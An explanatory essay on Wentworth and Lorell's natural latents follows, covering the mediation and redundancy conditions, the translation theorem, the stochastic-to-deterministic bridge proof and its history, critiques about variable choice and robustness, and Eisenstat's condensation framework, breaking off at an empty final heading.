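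A latent that satisfies mediation is a mediator, and Wentworth and Lorell call one that satisfies redundancy a "redund". A natural latent is both. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes it as capturing "all and only" the information that the observables share. A latent that left out some of this shared information would fail mediation, and one that included information found in only one observable would fail redundancy.

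Suppose a field contains only short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers, and let X₁ be a plant's height and X₂ the colour of its flower. Height and colour are strongly correlated across the field, but within either species, knowing the exact shade doesn't help predict the exact height. Species is therefore a mediator. It is also a redund, because either height or colour alone is enough to identify the species.

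### An example with two cameras

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* illustrates the two conditions with two cameras in opposite corners of a room. The cameras' footage is correlated because both show the same room, and the intended natural latent is what the room contains.

In a simpler version of the example, every quantity can be calculated. Suppose each camera takes one picture that records two facts. Both pictures record T, whether the lamp in the room is on. The first also records A, whether a moth is sitting on the first lens, and the second also records B, whether a moth is sitting on the second lens. T, A and B are independent, and each is true with probability 1/2. The pictures are then X₁ = (T, A) and X₂ = (T, B), with the following joint probabilities.

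| | Second: dark, clear | Second: dark, moth | Second: lit, clear | Second: lit, moth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: dark, clear | ⅛ | ⅛ | 0 | 0 |
| First: dark, moth | ⅛ | ⅛ | 0 | 0 |
| First: lit, clear | 0 | 0 | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| First: lit, moth | 0 | 0 | ⅛ | ⅛ |

The pictures share exactly one bit of information, the state of the lamp. Several possible latents produce these errors, in bits:

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by first picture | Uncertainty left by second picture |
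|---|---|---|---|
| T (lamp) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (T, A) (lamp and first moth) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A (first moth) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T and an unrelated coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp satisfies both conditions exactly. The pair (T, A) is a mediator because it completely determines the first picture, so nothing is left in that picture that could vary with the second. But the pair fails redundancy by one bit, because the second picture contains no information about the moth on the first lens. Bob could use T as his latent and treat that moth as random noise in the first picture. He would predict as well as Alice does, but nobody could recover (T, A) from his latent.

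The unrelated coin fails for a similar reason. It would have qualified under an earlier "stochastic" form of the theory, which required only that once either picture is known, the other adds no information about the latent.

### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redund over the same observables. In the camera example, suppose Bob's latent is a mediator, but one of its values, b, leaves open whether the lamp is on. Given b, each picture could then be lit or dark. Because the pictures are independent given b, any combination could occur, including a lit first picture with a dark second one. That combination never happens, so b must settle whether the lamp is on.

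A short calculation extends the argument to cases where the conditions hold only approximately. Let M be a mediator and R a redund, each possibly with some error. The uncertainty about R given M consists of a part that the first observable would remove and a part that it would leave:

H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁)

The part that it would leave is at most H(R|X₁), since extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. The part that it would remove is the information R shares with X₁ given M. It cannot exceed the information that R and X₂ *together* share with X₁ given M, so

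I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₂)

The last step holds because nothing can share more information with R than the uncertainty that R has. Putting the parts together gives

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

The right-hand side contains the mediation error of M and the two uncertainties that make up the redundancy error of R. If all three are zero, M determines R exactly, and if they are small, M leaves little uncertainty about R.

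Wentworth and Lorell reach the same result with diagrams. They start with a diagram in which M has arrows to X₁ and X₂, then attach a copy of R to each observable. Each copy adds at most one redundancy error to the total. The two copies are connected only through M, so they are independent given M. A variable can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if its value is already certain, so M must determine R. In their notation, the remaining uncertainty in R given M is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

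Three consequences follow for a natural latent.

1. It is the smallest mediator. A natural latent is a redund, so every mediator determines it and contains at least as much information.
2. It is the largest redund. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every redund.
3. It is unique up to relabelling. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

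When the conditions hold approximately, two natural latents leave only a small amount of uncertainty about each other.

### Why nothing weaker gives the guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem shows that Bob's latent determines it, as she wanted, because his latent is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if every latent Bob could have determines a mediator, that mediator must be natural.

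The proof uses the substitution that Bob made with the bent coins. Bob can adopt X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ is always a mediator. Once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could depend on X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also adopt X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these are the redundancy condition. The argument also works with errors. If every latent Bob might choose must leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's, then X₁ and X₂ must each leave at most ε bits.

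The converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator. Without it, she could choose a constant, which is a function of everything, and her guarantee would be true but useless. She could also choose a redund that captures only part of the shared information, such as whether the temperature is above 50°C when the data are two samples of a gas. Each sample determines the answer, so every mediator does too. But conditioning on it doesn't make the samples independent, because both also determine whether the temperature is 60°C or 90°C. Redundancy alone therefore makes a latent translatable into any adequate model, while mediation ensures that the latent includes all the shared information.

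### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists if and only if some deterministic constraint accounts for the whole connection between the two observables. Redundancy supplies the constraint, which is that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, and mediation means that the observables are independent given the value these functions share.

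This condition is visible in a table of joint probabilities. If we link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that sometimes occurs with it, then sort the rows and columns so that linked values are next to each other, the table splits into blocks with zeros everywhere outside them. If the observables are independent within every block, the block's label is the natural latent. The camera table has two such blocks, one for a dark room and one for a lit room.

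Any result of the first toss of Alice's coin can occur with any result of the second, so the table for the two tosses has no zeros and forms a single block. The tosses are correlated within that block, so two single tosses have no exact natural latent.

Information theorists studied both conditions long before anyone combined them this way. As *two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains, redundancy corresponds to Gács and Körner's measure of common information, and mediation to Wyner's. The Gács–Körner measure is the greatest entropy a variable can have if each observable alone determines it. Wyner's is the least information a latent can carry about the observables if they are independent given that latent. The mutual information between the observables always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal.

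For the cameras, all three measures are 1 bit. For two tosses of the bent coin, the Gács–Körner measure is 0, the mutual information is 0.32 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.74 bits. Alice's latent, the identity of the coin, carries exactly 0.74 bits about the tosses, which is the least that any mediator can carry. It still isn't natural, because a single toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was.

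The two measures are rarely equal in noisy data, so in practice the framework depends on approximation, which improves with longer records. Suppose Alice's coin is tossed twenty times, and let X₁ be the first ten results and X₂ the last ten. The identity of the coin is still an exact mediator, and now either batch leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it. Any latent Bob uses to explain the resemblance between the batches can leave no more than about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so it must carry almost all the information about which coin it is. With single tosses, the limit was 0.94 bits out of a possible 1, which guaranteed very little.

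### A thousand coin flips, a gas and a die

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. An experimenter has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The experimenter flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the results, which is whichever side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, the bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redund.

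Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but the two may differ when the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of 0.06 and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so a rough estimate of the average is 0.06 bits.

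The formula ε_med + 2ε_red gives an upper limit of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median, given the bias. This limit is higher than necessary because the formula counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch contributes nothing to it. Counting each batch's error separately halves the limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

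The example shows that a mediator determines a redund, but the median is far from being a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, because each gives a good estimate of the bias, and the median accounts for less than 1 of those bits.

Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as a standard example of a natural latent. In their example, a gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, and the observables are the detailed states of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. Temperature satisfies approximate redundancy because each chunk contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of it, and the two estimates agree almost exactly. It satisfies approximate mediation because chaotic collisions destroy any finer relationship between the chunks, so their detailed states are approximately independent given the temperature.

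Bob might instead explain the connection between the chunks by the exact path of every molecule in the gas between them. His latent would be far more complicated than Alice's, and he might never have thought of temperature. But if his latent accounts for the connection, it determines the temperature to within the errors.

A similar example is a system in which one component stays fixed over a long period while the rest loses all trace of its earlier state. The fixed component can be determined from either the early state or the late state, and the two states have nothing else in common, so it is approximately a natural latent between them. This matches the result of the Telephone version for the sealed box of gas, but over a finite time.

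Whether a die's bias counts as a natural latent depends on how the rolls are divided into observables. If each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, the bias is a mediator but fails the redundancy condition, because a single roll provides very little information about it. The bias does satisfy a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the estimate barely change when any one roll is left out. However, the error bound for this weaker form grows with the number of observables and is poor for 1,000 of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, so that either half gives approximately the same estimate of the bias.

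They present the gas and the die as intuitive examples, without calculating the errors. Both involve a continuous quantity, which creates a difficulty the lamp didn't have. No finite amount of data fixes every decimal place of a bias or a temperature, so the latent has to be a rounded value. For the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, one could divide the range of possible biases into ten equal bands and take the band as the latent. Either batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, which is the redundancy error. The mediation error is about 1 bit, because both batches also give information about where the bias lies within the band. Wider bands reduce the redundancy error and increase the mediation error.

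The guarantee of translation still holds despite this difficulty, because it requires only redundancy. Alice can usually make the error as small as she likes by rounding more coarsely, and every mediator will then determine her rounded value to within the corresponding limit.

### What a pass means

The person running the test supplies a joint probability distribution, a division of the data into at least two observables, and a candidate latent with its probabilities given those observables. The test returns a mediation error and a redundancy error, and the person decides how large an error to accept. The test therefore has both safeguards suggested by the history of empirical meaning, because its assumptions are explicit and it rejects some concepts, such as the pair (T, A).

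If a latent has a small redundancy error, every adequate model must determine it. A model is adequate if it assigns the same probabilities to the observables and its latents explain the whole connection between them. A latent with a large redundancy error is optional, because there is an adequate model, with X₁ or X₂ as its latent, from which it can't be recovered. The theorems establish this distinction between grounded and replaceable concepts for any pair of observables.

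The distinction between grounded and optional concepts differs from the old one between theoretical and observational terms. Temperature in the gas example is theoretical, because neither agent receives it as data and a camera would not show it, but it passes the test and is therefore grounded. The moth on the first lens fails the test, so it is optional even though it is visible in the first picture.

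A concept can fail the test and still be real. The moth is as real as the lamp, and a third camera pointed at the first lens would provide a second source of information about it. A concept can also pass without referring to anything that exists. Two long extracts from Conan Doyle's stories might each establish that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, and a model of the two extracts would need that information whether or not he exists.

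The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the translation is easy. It shows that some function leads from Bob's latent to Alice's, but that function might be too complicated for anyone to find or compute. Bob's latent in the theorem is everything his model uses to connect the observables, so the temperature may be spread across thousands of his variables, with no single variable representing it. Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that real systems will often represent natural latents more directly. A system benefits from the smallest mediator if it has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel, and from the largest redund if it has to reason reliably when any single input might be missing. These are arguments about what training or evolution would favour, and the paper doesn't prove them.

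One of Kaplan's two manoeuvres against Carnap's criterion is to add definitions to a theory until a failed term passes. This has no effect on the natural latent conditions. Mediation and redundancy involve only the candidate latent and the observables, so adding other latents to the model cannot make a failed candidate pass.

Splitting a concept is more troublesome. Suppose a model of the two cameras replaces the lamp with two bits, U and V. U is a fair coin toss unrelated to the room. V equals T if the coin lands heads and the opposite of T if it lands tails. Each bit alone is independent of both pictures, so each fails mediation and redundancy by a full bit. The pair also fails redundancy by one bit, because neither picture reveals the coin. Yet the pair determines T, which satisfies both conditions perfectly. Someone who tested the model's variables one at a time, or all together, would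 conclude that it had no natural latent. They would have to test functions of those variables to find the lamp, and a large network has far too many to try them all.

The guarantee could be useful to scientists if their theories satisfied its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist could ensure that a concept survives future changes of theory by checking that it is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the current theory predicts correctly. Any later theory that made the same predictions about those parts, and explained the connection between them, would have to determine the old concept, much as general relativity has to reproduce Newton's theory where Newton's theory works. The scientist could check this without knowing anything about the later theory.

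The protection covers only the data that the scientist used because, as *a visual guide to natural latents* emphasises, a latent is natural relative to a dataset. If someone painted all the tulips in the world blue, "short plant with a red flower" would no longer pick out tulips, and anyone modelling the new data would have to change the latent. A latent is also natural relative to how the data is divided into observables. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on what counts as X₁ and X₂, but they could divide the same data differently.

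## Where the natural latent test breaks: noise, errors and the choice of variables

The translation theorem takes the division of the data as given. Its other conditions are also hard to meet with noisy data and real networks.

### Latents that carry noise

In the example of the two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the exact bias fails the redundancy condition because neither batch determines it to every decimal place. Yet the two batches give similar estimates of the bias. One batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about it, and the second adds only half a bit.

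Wentworth and Lorell's original definition of a natural latent allowed for this kind of agreement. They now distinguish two versions, which share the mediation condition but differ on redundancy:

- For a *stochastic* natural latent, someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The errors are I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂).
- A *deterministic* natural latent meets the stricter condition used so far, with errors H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂).

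The bias has stochastic redundancy errors of about half a bit each, no matter how many decimal places it includes. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because the information gained about a latent can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about it.

A latent can pass the stochastic version even if it includes irrelevant noise, such as the unrelated coin toss in the camera example, or a million such tosses. If Alice's latent combines the lamp with one coin and Bob's combines it with another, both pass, but neither determines the other. A test of grounded concepts must rule this out, and Wentworth and Lorell built their 2025 translation theorem on the deterministic version.

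But the stochastic version is easier to search for. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that one can search a dataset for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. This search would be more useful if a theorem guaranteed that a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does.

### The bridge theorem

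If a stochastic natural latent is exact, it is easy to prove that a deterministic one also exists, because the block label in the table of joint probabilities is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof and worked on the problem themselves for about four months. In August 2025 they announced a proof that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic latent has errors of at most about 9ε.

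The first step of the argument replaced the latent with a fresh random draw that depended only on X₁, so X₂ gave no further information about it once X₁ was known. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown that this resampling increased the other errors only by a limited factor. The second step took the best latents of this kind and merged any two values that could occur with the same observations. Merging made none of the errors worse, and afterwards X₁ determined the latent.

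That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the resampling step while trying to improve the constant. The proof used an approximation to the KL divergence that works only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome. The construction shrank the probabilities and the differences between them together, so the ratios never got close to 1. Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample in which nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, and with Lorell's help they strengthened it until the error had no upper bound. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical checks and attributed them to rounding errors.

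At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling does work if one measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, and its square root behaves like a distance, so the errors from successive steps are easy to add up. Under this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell was unsure whether there was a good reason to prefer this measure, other than that it made the proof work.

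In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen describe their search for counterexamples to the bridge theorem. When each observable had two possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the highest ratio they found was about 1.79, but their optimiser often got stuck in local optima, and this problem quickly got worse as they added values.

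They also noticed that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of one observable has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about that observable that remains once the other is known. One of these latents is often close to the best possible, but both can be far from it. In the two-camera example, each has an error of one bit, while the lamp has none.

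In August 2026, Lorell published a proof that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. It was written with the help of AI models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also holds for a version of the conjecture that another researcher had already written independently in Lean. Other contributors reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, the lowest value reported so far. A machine-checked version also covers more than two observables, with a limit that depends on how many there are. A construction shows that no constant below 1.948 can work. Since this is above 1.82, Harwood and Gillen's search must have missed the worst cases.

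A constant of 96 is still too large for most uses. A latent that never varies always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem gives new information only if the stochastic latent's total error is less than a ninety-sixth of that. The two batches of flips have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, which puts the threshold at about 0.04 bits, but the bias, as a stochastic latent, has a total error of about 1 bit. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful here, even though dividing the range of biases into ten bands gives a good deterministic latent, with a total error of about 1.6 bits. If the true constant is near 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, proving it would cover cases like this one. Lorell also wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent.

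None of this affected the translation theorem, which doesn't rely on the bridge. The bridge adds a reason to expect that a search for stochastic latents will lead to deterministic ones.

### A case where the bridge fails

The theorem limits the sum of the errors. A stronger version, which one researcher working on the problem wanted, is false. It would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would limit only the redundancy errors. A reader posted a counterexample that the AI model Claude Opus 5 had worked out.

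Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y be a record of it that is wrong one time in ten. The stochastic latent V equals X with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank.

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (reveals X one time in ten) | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The stronger version rules out a constant latent, the obvious replacement for V, because its mediation error is slightly higher than V's. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits in total, ten times those of V. If V revealed X only one time in a hundred, the ratio would be a hundred, so no constant factor could cover every case.

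V can do this because it randomly behaves like the constant most of the time and like the copy occasionally, so its errors lie between theirs. A deterministic latent has to be one or the other. Allowing the mediation error to rise by just 0.053 bits makes the constant acceptable again and removes the problem. So a test shouldn't have a hard cutoff for mediation, because a tiny change in the cutoff can force a large change in the latent.

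### Four sensors and two answers

The choice of variables is a more serious problem than noise, because it can change the result even when every condition holds exactly. Suppose a building has four sensors. Sensors 1 and 2 both report whether the heating is on (T), and sensors 3 and 4 report whether the alarm is set (U). T and U are independent, and each is true half the time. To run the natural latent test, someone has to group the sensors into observables.

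| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent | Information in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1 and 3 | Sensors 2 and 4 | T and U | 2 bits |
| Sensor 1 | Sensors 2, 3 and 4 | T | 1 bit |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 3 and 4 | a constant | 0 bits |

All three results are exact, and the building is the same in each. If each sensor is a separate observable, there is no natural latent, because a mediator has to include both T and U, and no single sensor reveals both. The pair would satisfy the weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the latent can still be determined when any one sensor is removed.

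Text has the same problem. If one observable is the odd-numbered words of a novel and the other is the even-numbered words, they share almost everything, down to who is speaking in each line. If the observables are the first and last chapters, they share the language, the author's style and the main characters, but little information about any particular conversation. The split therefore determines how fine-grained a concept has to be to pass.

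A partial remedy is to try many splits and report how often a concept passes the test. There are seven ways to divide the four sensors into two groups, and in four of them both groups reveal T. This count is more informative than a single pass or fail, but it still depends on the choice of sensors.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised a related objection in their 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme. In their example, two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The side can be determined from either position, so it is redundant information. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In these coordinates, the side can be determined only from the centre of mass, so it is no longer redundant. Goodman's "grue" raised the same difficulty for choosing a vocabulary.

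Wentworth replied that the world gives strong reasons to prefer some variables over others. Causes act locally, so a variable should describe one small region of space and time, not a blend of the states of five distant regions. An agent's senses don't deliver such blends either. One can still redescribe each region separately, but that doesn't change the information in it, so it can't affect a natural latent.

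One of the three critics answered that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines many distant particles. A chain of small, overlapping local changes can also add up to a change that isn't local. Even if Wentworth is right about blending, the four sensors show that locality doesn't determine which variables to use. Each sensor is local and its reading is unblended, yet regrouping the sensors is enough to change the test's result.

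### Whether the gas example depends on the observer

Wentworth's strongest example of concepts that belong to the world is a gas in a box. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* models the gas as tiny billiard balls whose starting positions have infinitely many decimal places. As the balls collide, later and later digits affect the large-scale behaviour, so anyone who knows only finitely many digits can soon predict nothing except the few quantities that the collisions leave unchanged. Wentworth concludes that this is a fact about the gas and would be the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

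*Abstractions are not Natural* and other critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis doubt that different minds will converge in this way. Some argue that even thermodynamics depends on the observer. Boltzmann's entropy measures how many detailed arrangements of the particles fit a given large-scale description. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells before they can count them. The laws of motion don't determine the size of the cells. If physicists instead track the exact probabilities, the entropy never rises. Temperature also has no single physical basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature.

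These points count against natural latents less than they seem to. Halving the size of every cell adds a constant to the entropy of a gas with a fixed number of particles, without changing its energy or temperature. The redundancy condition also allows temperature to have more than one physical basis, because the functions that recover it from the two observables can be completely different. In a hot oven, for example, the two observables could be the motion of the air molecules and the glow of the walls, since the temperature can be worked out from either.

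The observer's choice of what to predict, and when, is harder to remove. Two neighbouring chunks of gas share many details just after their molecules collide, but not a moment later. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar point about a gear, whose speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but to nobody in another galaxy. The gas example works well because there is a long interval in which everything except a few quantities has been lost and those few have not yet changed. Politeness, inflation and chess openings may or may not have such an interval, and each would have to be checked separately.

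### Whether short summaries exist

Nate Soares, another critic, agrees with Wentworth about the gas. Someone who understands the physics can make the standard statistical prediction of a particle's speed, and extra intelligence wouldn't improve that prediction unless it allowed a perfect simulation. Soares hoped that "tree" and "window" might be somewhat similar in this respect, and spent many hours going through Wentworth's mathematics to find out.

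Soares's main objection to Wentworth's resampling theorem was that it needed infinitely many variables, while there are only finitely many windows. Natural latents have since removed this requirement.

The other complaint was about a theorem on short summaries of data. If the heights in a survey of thousands of people follow a bell curve, for example, their mean and variance contain all the survey's information about the curve. According to the theorem, when such a short summary exists, the probabilities must have a particular simple form. Wentworth had hoped the theorem would explain why the world is so easy to summarise, but Soares pointed out that it assumes the summary exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap.

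Chan, Lang and Jenner reached a similar verdict. Wentworth had said it was basically proved that distant parts of the world share only short summaries, but none of the theorems implied that the summaries were short. Wentworth conceded that the claim had been too strong.

This gap remains in the newer theory. The translation theorem describes what follows if a latent is natural, but not how often natural latents occur in the world. Soares guesses that there are a great many natural abstractions once the definition is loose enough to include windows, and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which ones it notices. That would not make the test wrong, but passing it would be weaker evidence that a particular network had learned the concept.

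### Models that almost agree

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, which two trained networks never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examines the case where the predictions are only approximately the same, with discouraging results.

Suppose the observables are two strings of 1,000 random bits. In Alice's model they are unrelated. Bob's model is identical, except that with probability 1% the second string is a copy of the first. The two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point.

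Alice's natural latent is a constant, because the strings are independent in her model. Bob's latent contains the copied string when there is a copy and the word "none" when there isn't. This is an almost perfect natural latent in his model, because the strings are independent given its value and each string alone leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. It contains about 10 bits of information on average, and Alice's constant determines none of it. If copying were a thousand times rarer and the strings a thousand times longer, the two models would be even harder to tell apart, but Bob's latent would still contain about 10 bits that Alice's doesn't determine.

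*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having a conditional entropy near zero, and warns that this may differ from other meanings of the phrase. In the example, someone who always guessed "none" would be right about Bob's latent 99% of the time but would still be missing 10 bits on average, because the rare misses are so large.

One response is that concepts should be this sensitive. If Alice ever saw two identical strings of 1,000 bits, she should adopt Bob's model at once, just as one clever experiment can overturn a theory of the brain. That seems right for a scientist who keeps observing, but it is less reassuring for someone comparing two finished networks, because networks are likely to differ most on rare events. A grounded concept in one network might be missing from another that predicts nearly as well, and we could not tell from the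 theorem whether the concept or the second network was flawed.

### Latents that explain only part of the connection

Bob's latent also has to account for the whole connection between the observables, and any connection it leaves unexplained raises the limit on Alice's uncertainty. Suppose the two halves of a long document share 500 bits of information, and a candidate latent inside a network explains 99% of it. The remaining 5 bits are the mediation error. A yes-or-no concept contains at most 1 bit, so a limit of 5 bits doesn't guarantee that the candidate determines it.

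In a transformer, the first half of a document, together with all the activity the network computes from it, is certain to mediate between the two halves, because the network's predictions about the second half depend on nothing else. But this latent includes the text itself, which already determines every redundant concept. To learn anything about the network, we would need a smaller latent, such as the activity of one layer at the last word of the first half. That may not be a mediator, because when the network processes later words, it can also use its activity at words before that one.

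The theorem is therefore easiest to apply where it is least informative.

### Measuring the errors on a trained network

For text or images, the errors have to be estimated from samples, and simple counting gives poor estimates. Suppose 1,000 documents are each cut into two halves, and no half appears twice. Each half then occurs with only one label in the sample, so counting gives a redundancy error of zero for any label, even the result of a coin toss. Counting would also give about 10 bits of mutual information between the halves, even if they had been paired at random.

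A better way to test redundancy is to train one predictor to guess the latent from the first half of a document and another to guess it from the second half, then score both on new documents. Each predictor's score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value. Apart from sampling error, this score can't fall below the true conditional entropy, so low scores from both predictors are good evidence that the concept is redundant.

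A high score is harder to interpret. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a function, like those used in cryptography, that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output determines its input, so the conditional entropy is zero, but no realistic predictor could recover the input. They argue that a theory of shared concepts has to account for how minds encode information as well as how much they have. Wentworth agreed and replied that this had become the main focus of the work.

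Mediation is even harder to measure than redundancy. Its error is the difference between two uncertainties, H(X₂|Λ) − H(X₂|Λ,X₁). A predictor overestimates both, so the estimated difference could be too high or too low. If knowing X₁ doesn't improve a prediction of X₂ from the latent, the latent may be a mediator, or the predictor may have missed the connection between X₁ and X₂. The translation guarantee needs only redundancy, so it doesn't depend on this measurement.

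As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured mediation and redundancy errors for a latent in a trained network. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced plans to test the hypothesis. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but these used the older idea of information that survives at a distance. He argued that it was too early for large experiments because it was hard to know whether they would measure the right thing. The definitions have settled since then, and checking redundancy requires predictors no more complicated than ordinary probes.

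## Condensation: a test for many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but most data contain concepts at several levels. Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang illustrate this with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. Each cluster's centre matters only for the points in that cluster, each group's centre matters for two clusters, and the shape matters for every point. A latent that included all of this could not be inferred from a single point, and one that included only the shape would not explain the clusters.

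In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published a theory called condensation, which scores a whole set of latents at once. An introduction titled *Condensation* compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerk wants to carry as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so if differential equations have a separate notebook tagged with both subjects, the clerk carries that material only once for a visitor who asks about both.

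### Scoring a set of latents

The test starts from given variables, X₁ to Xₙ, and their joint probabilities. Eisenstat avoids the word "observable" because dividing observations into variables already involves concepts, and because an agent may take as given something it believes in but can't see. For a learned model, the given variables can be its observables.

A candidate model has one latent, Y_A, for each non-empty set A of given variables. The set A is the latent's scope, the variables that the concept is about. Three given variables therefore require seven latents, although most of them may be constants that contain no information. The only requirement is that each given variable can be worked out from all the latents whose scopes include it.

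A question asks for the values of some set B of the given variables. Answering it means reading every latent whose scope overlaps B. Eisenstat's simple score adds up the entropies of these latents. The conditioned score, which the main results use, counts only what each latent adds to the broader ones:

χ(B) = Σ H(Y_A | Y_⊋A), summed over all scopes A that overlap B

Here Y_⊋A is the set of all latents whose scopes contain A and at least one more variable. If A overlaps B, these broader scopes do too, so the reader already has their latents. In the notebook analogy, a book on fluid mechanics can be written for a reader who also has the one on differential equations.

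The score cannot be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answer. It is at least the joint entropy of the latents that someone reads, because it can count information they share more than once. That joint entropy is at least H(X_B), because those latents determine the answer.

In a small example from Jan Kirchner, an AI researcher, a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens is then one of two equally likely words from that topic, *cat* or *dog* for animals and *hammer* or *saw* for tools. The example contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The following table shows how many bits several ways of filing this information require.

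| Filing | Any one token | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each raw token at its own scope | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic at {1, 2, 3}, word choices at their own scopes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic at {2, 3}, all of token 1 at {1} | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything at {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When raw tokens are stored, answering a question about two tokens requires reading 4 bits, because the reader gets the topic twice. Filing the topic under all three tokens reduces this to 3 bits, the entropy of the answer. If the topic is filed only under tokens 2 and 3, the latent for token 1 must also include it, so a question about tokens 1 and 2 again requires reading 4 bits. The last row resembles a compressed file, which is as short as possible overall but has to be read in full to answer any question.

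The test also rejects latents that carry noise. If an unrelated coin toss were added to the topic, every question would require one more bit. The test likewise rejects the model of the two cameras that replaced the lamp with two random-looking bits, U and V. Condensation treats latents with the same scope as one variable, so U and V together count as 2 bits, while the lamp counts as 1. The score shows that this model is wasteful, but someone would still have to find the simpler latent, the lamp.

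These results depend on allowing questions about several variables at once. Raw tokens have a perfect score on every question about a single token, so if visitors could ask about only one token at a time, no shared concept would improve the score. *Condensation* acknowledges that allowing questions about several variables and having the clerk fetch every notebook with a matching tag are both hard to justify except by the theorems they lead to. The score also leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks.

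### When a perfect score is possible

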